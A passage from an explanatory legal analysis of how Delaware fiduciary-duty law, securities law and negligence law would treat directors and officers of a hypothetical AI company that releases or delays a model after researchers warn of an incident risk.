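Any officer who urged the release knowing it was illegal is also at risk. The stockholder could probably include those officers in the same suit, because four of the directors who would otherwise decide whether to sue them took part in the violation.

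### Version E: the board delays and investors sue

The directors find the researchers more convincing and wait two months. A competitor launches first, the company loses the expected $400 million in sales, and its share price falls. No incident follows the release. The safeguard may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Investors sue the directors for the lost sales.

Shareholders who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose. The researchers are employees, so section 141(e) protects directors who relied on them in good faith. The business judgment rule also protects the directors, as it did in the Market Basket case, where directors stopped a successful chief executive from running the company. The delay wasn't waste under the MPower ruling, because the company got two months of safety work in exchange for the sales it gave up. The exculpation clause would cover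 any carelessness in estimating the cost.

The investors have no oversight claim either, since the directors neither ignored a warning nor let the company break the law. The lost sales are the company's loss, so the demand requirement applies. If the investors argued that the directors gave public safety too much weight, they would also need to own enough shares to meet the threshold in section 367.

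The executives' lower estimate doesn't help the investors. If a court won't hold directors liable merely because the researchers turned out to be right, the same applies to the executives. The result could change if the directors had a private reason for delay, such as owning a large stake in the competitor. The executives face little risk from this suit as long as they didn't keep telling investors that the launch was on schedule.

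The directors may still find version E less comfortable than its legal position suggests, because everyone can see that they gave up $400 million but not whether doing so prevented an incident.

### The five versions compared

A question mark means that the answer is uncertain.

| Version | Does section 141(e) help? | Does the business judgment rule help? | Does the exculpation clause help? | Would an oversight claim survive dismissal? | Are officers at risk? | Main decisions |
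|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: memo withheld | Yes | Probably (?) | Yes, against claims of carelessness | Probably not, unless the board had no reporting system (?) | Yes, though the board may control the claim | DAVA, *Trans Union*, *Haley*, Blue Bell |
| B: one-line summary | Doubtful (?) | Doubtful (?) | Yes, and the directors may depend on it | Probably not (?) | Yes, though the board may control the claim | *Trans Union*, Disney (2000), both Boeing rulings |
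| C: full hearing, limited release | Yes | Yes | Probably not needed | No | Very little | Boeing (2026), *Boardwalk*, *Bingle* |
| D: knowingly illegal release | No | No | No | Yes, but the damages are uncertain (?) | Yes | *Massey*, Regions Bank |
| E: delay | Yes | Yes | Probably not needed | No | Very little | Market Basket, MPower |

### If one director is an AI scientist

Suppose one of the six outsiders is a professor of machine learning who has read the researchers' memo and thinks the chance of an incident is about 5%. By her own estimate, an immediate full release has an expected cost of $1 billion, much more than the cost of waiting.

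In version B she says nothing and votes for the release. Section 141(e) depends on what each director believed, so she can't claim to have relied on the chief executive's assurance. Her position resembles that of Salvatore Muoio in the Emerging Communications case, who voted for a price that he could tell from his own expertise was too low. Her defense is stronger than his because she has no financial ties to the executives, and because a director can honestly accept a 5% chance of disaster if she thinks the model will do enough good. But she needs a reason of that kind, and wanting to avoid annoying the chief executive isn't enough. It is uncertain whether a court would treat her silence as bad faith.

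Even if she is liable, a stockholder may not be able to sue her. She and the chief executive are two of the seven directors, and the other five could decide whether the company should bring the claim. She would have more to fear from a bankruptcy administrator, or from a later board that wanted to recover the money.

In version C the professor tells her colleagues that she doubts the executives, hears the evaluator and votes for the limited release. A change of mind like this isn't suspicious in itself. According to the complaint in the first Disney case, three directors "denounced the decision" to hire Michael Ovitz when they first heard about it, yet the board's later vote for his contract was apparently unanimous. Veasey saw no specific facts to suggest that anything other than discussion and reflection had changed the three directors' minds.

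Her doubts also affect the other directors, who now know that the expert among them disagrees with the executives. If they had ignored her, they would have found it harder to say that they had no reason to question the executives' estimate. They took her doubts seriously by sending the question to the evaluator.

### If the executives gain from the release

Now suppose that the chief executive owns shares worth $300 million and will receive a bonus of $30 million if the model launches this quarter. The bonus is a bigger problem than the shares, even though it is worth much less.

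The chief executive has a reason to worry about an incident, because the shares would lose value after one. Disney's stockholders claimed that its chief executive, Michael Eisner, had favored a lavish contract for Ovitz in order to raise his own pay. Veasey agreed with the trial court that this made little sense, partly because Eisner held several million stock options, which the contract would have made less valuable. The $30 million bonus is different, because the chief executive would keep it even if an incident happened a month later.

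Neither the shares nor the bonus removes the business judgment rule's presumption, because only one of the seven directors has the conflict. The outcome depends on whether the other six knew about it. In version C, a board that knows about the bonus and hires an independent evaluator has handled the conflict sensibly. In versions A and B, the bonus makes the chief executive's conduct look disloyal rather than careless, as John Haley's undisclosed pay proposal did for his.

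Section 144, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, limits challenges to a deal between a company and one of its officers if a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. This can protect the bonus agreement, but probably not the release, which is a transaction with customers. A defendant might argue for a wider reading because the section applies to an "act or transaction involving" an officer.

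To recover the bonus, a stockholder would probably have to prove a breach of duty. Boeing's stockholders argued that directors and officers had been unjustly enriched by incentive pay tied to unsafe production targets. They conceded that this claim depended on their claims for breach of duty, so Zurn dismissed it too.

### Claims against officers

In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* that officers owe the same duties as directors. Officers have fewer protections, however. Section 141(e) does not cover them, and neither does section 365(b), which refers only to a director's decision. Wachtell Lipton notes that courts have also extended oversight claims to officers. The business judgment rule does give officers some protection. Under an earlier ruling that Zurn quotes, an officer, like a director, is presumed to respond to a red flag loyally, in good faith and on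 an informed basis.

An exculpation clause can cover only certain officers. The law firm Mintz (2022) lists the president, the chief executive, the chief operating, financial, legal and accounting officers, the controller and the treasurer. A clause can also cover executives named in the company's public filings as its most highly paid, and people who have agreed in writing to accept legal papers as officers. The clause does not protect a head of product or chief scientist who belongs to none of these groups.

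The clause never covers officers in a derivative suit, so it protects even the listed officers mainly when stockholders sue over their own losses, for example in a merger.

### Securities claims

Investors can sue under federal law if a company misled them about its business. Suppose that a week after the researchers sent their memo, the invented company announces that testing found no serious risk. Investors who bought shares after the announcement and lost money when the incident revealed the truth would base their claim on the announcement and what the company knew, and would not have to show that the directors failed in their oversight. An exculpation clause would not protect anyone from this claim, because it covers only breaches of fiduciary duty.

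Boeing's directors won in Delaware while federal claims over the same accident continued. In 2024 a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss an investors' class action and let the securities claims in a related derivative suit go ahead. Yim and colleagues explain that the federal claims concern what Boeing told investors about its oversight, whereas the Delaware case concerned the oversight itself. In August 2026 an appeals court reversed the order that had let the class action investors sue as a group, because they had not offered a sufficiently reliable way to calculate the whole group's losses.

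A good record that helps the directors in one court can therefore hurt the company in another. The minutes in version C show that the directors took the 8% estimate seriously, but they also prove that the company knew about it. If the company says in its launch announcement that nobody inside it had raised serious concerns, investors will quote the minutes against it. The Akerman lawyers in Law360 recommend checking every public claim about an AI system's abilities against the latest internal technical assessment before the claim is published. An AI developer could do the same with its claims about safety.

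### Government enforcement and injury suits

Regulators and prosecutors can act against a company without proving that its directors were disloyal to stockholders. Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice required it to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, according to Zurn. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 planes within hours of the door-plug accident. In version D, California's attorney general could seek a penalty from the invented company whether or not any stockholder sued.

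Consumer protection agencies can act if a company misleads its customers about safety, often without having to prove intent to deceive. They can sometimes pursue executives who took part, and an exculpation clause does not protect those executives either.

The banks and shops that lost money when the payments network failed might sue the company for negligence. They would rarely have a claim against a director who hadn't personally taken part in the wrongdoing. The business judgment rule would not protect the company, because it concerns the duties directors owe to the company and its stockholders. The company could still win on other grounds, such as the limits courts often place on claims for purely financial losses. It would also argue that the criminals were to blame.

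If the case went ahead, a judge or jury would have to decide whether a reasonably careful company would have waited. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose nearly all of the $20 billion is compensation for victims. Waiting would have cost $400 million, so by Hand's test the release was negligent under the researchers' estimate of 8% but not under the executives' 0.5%. Courts don't always apply the test so literally, but the company's liability to the victims could depend on which estimate was more reasonable, even though a Delaware court would have left that question to the board.
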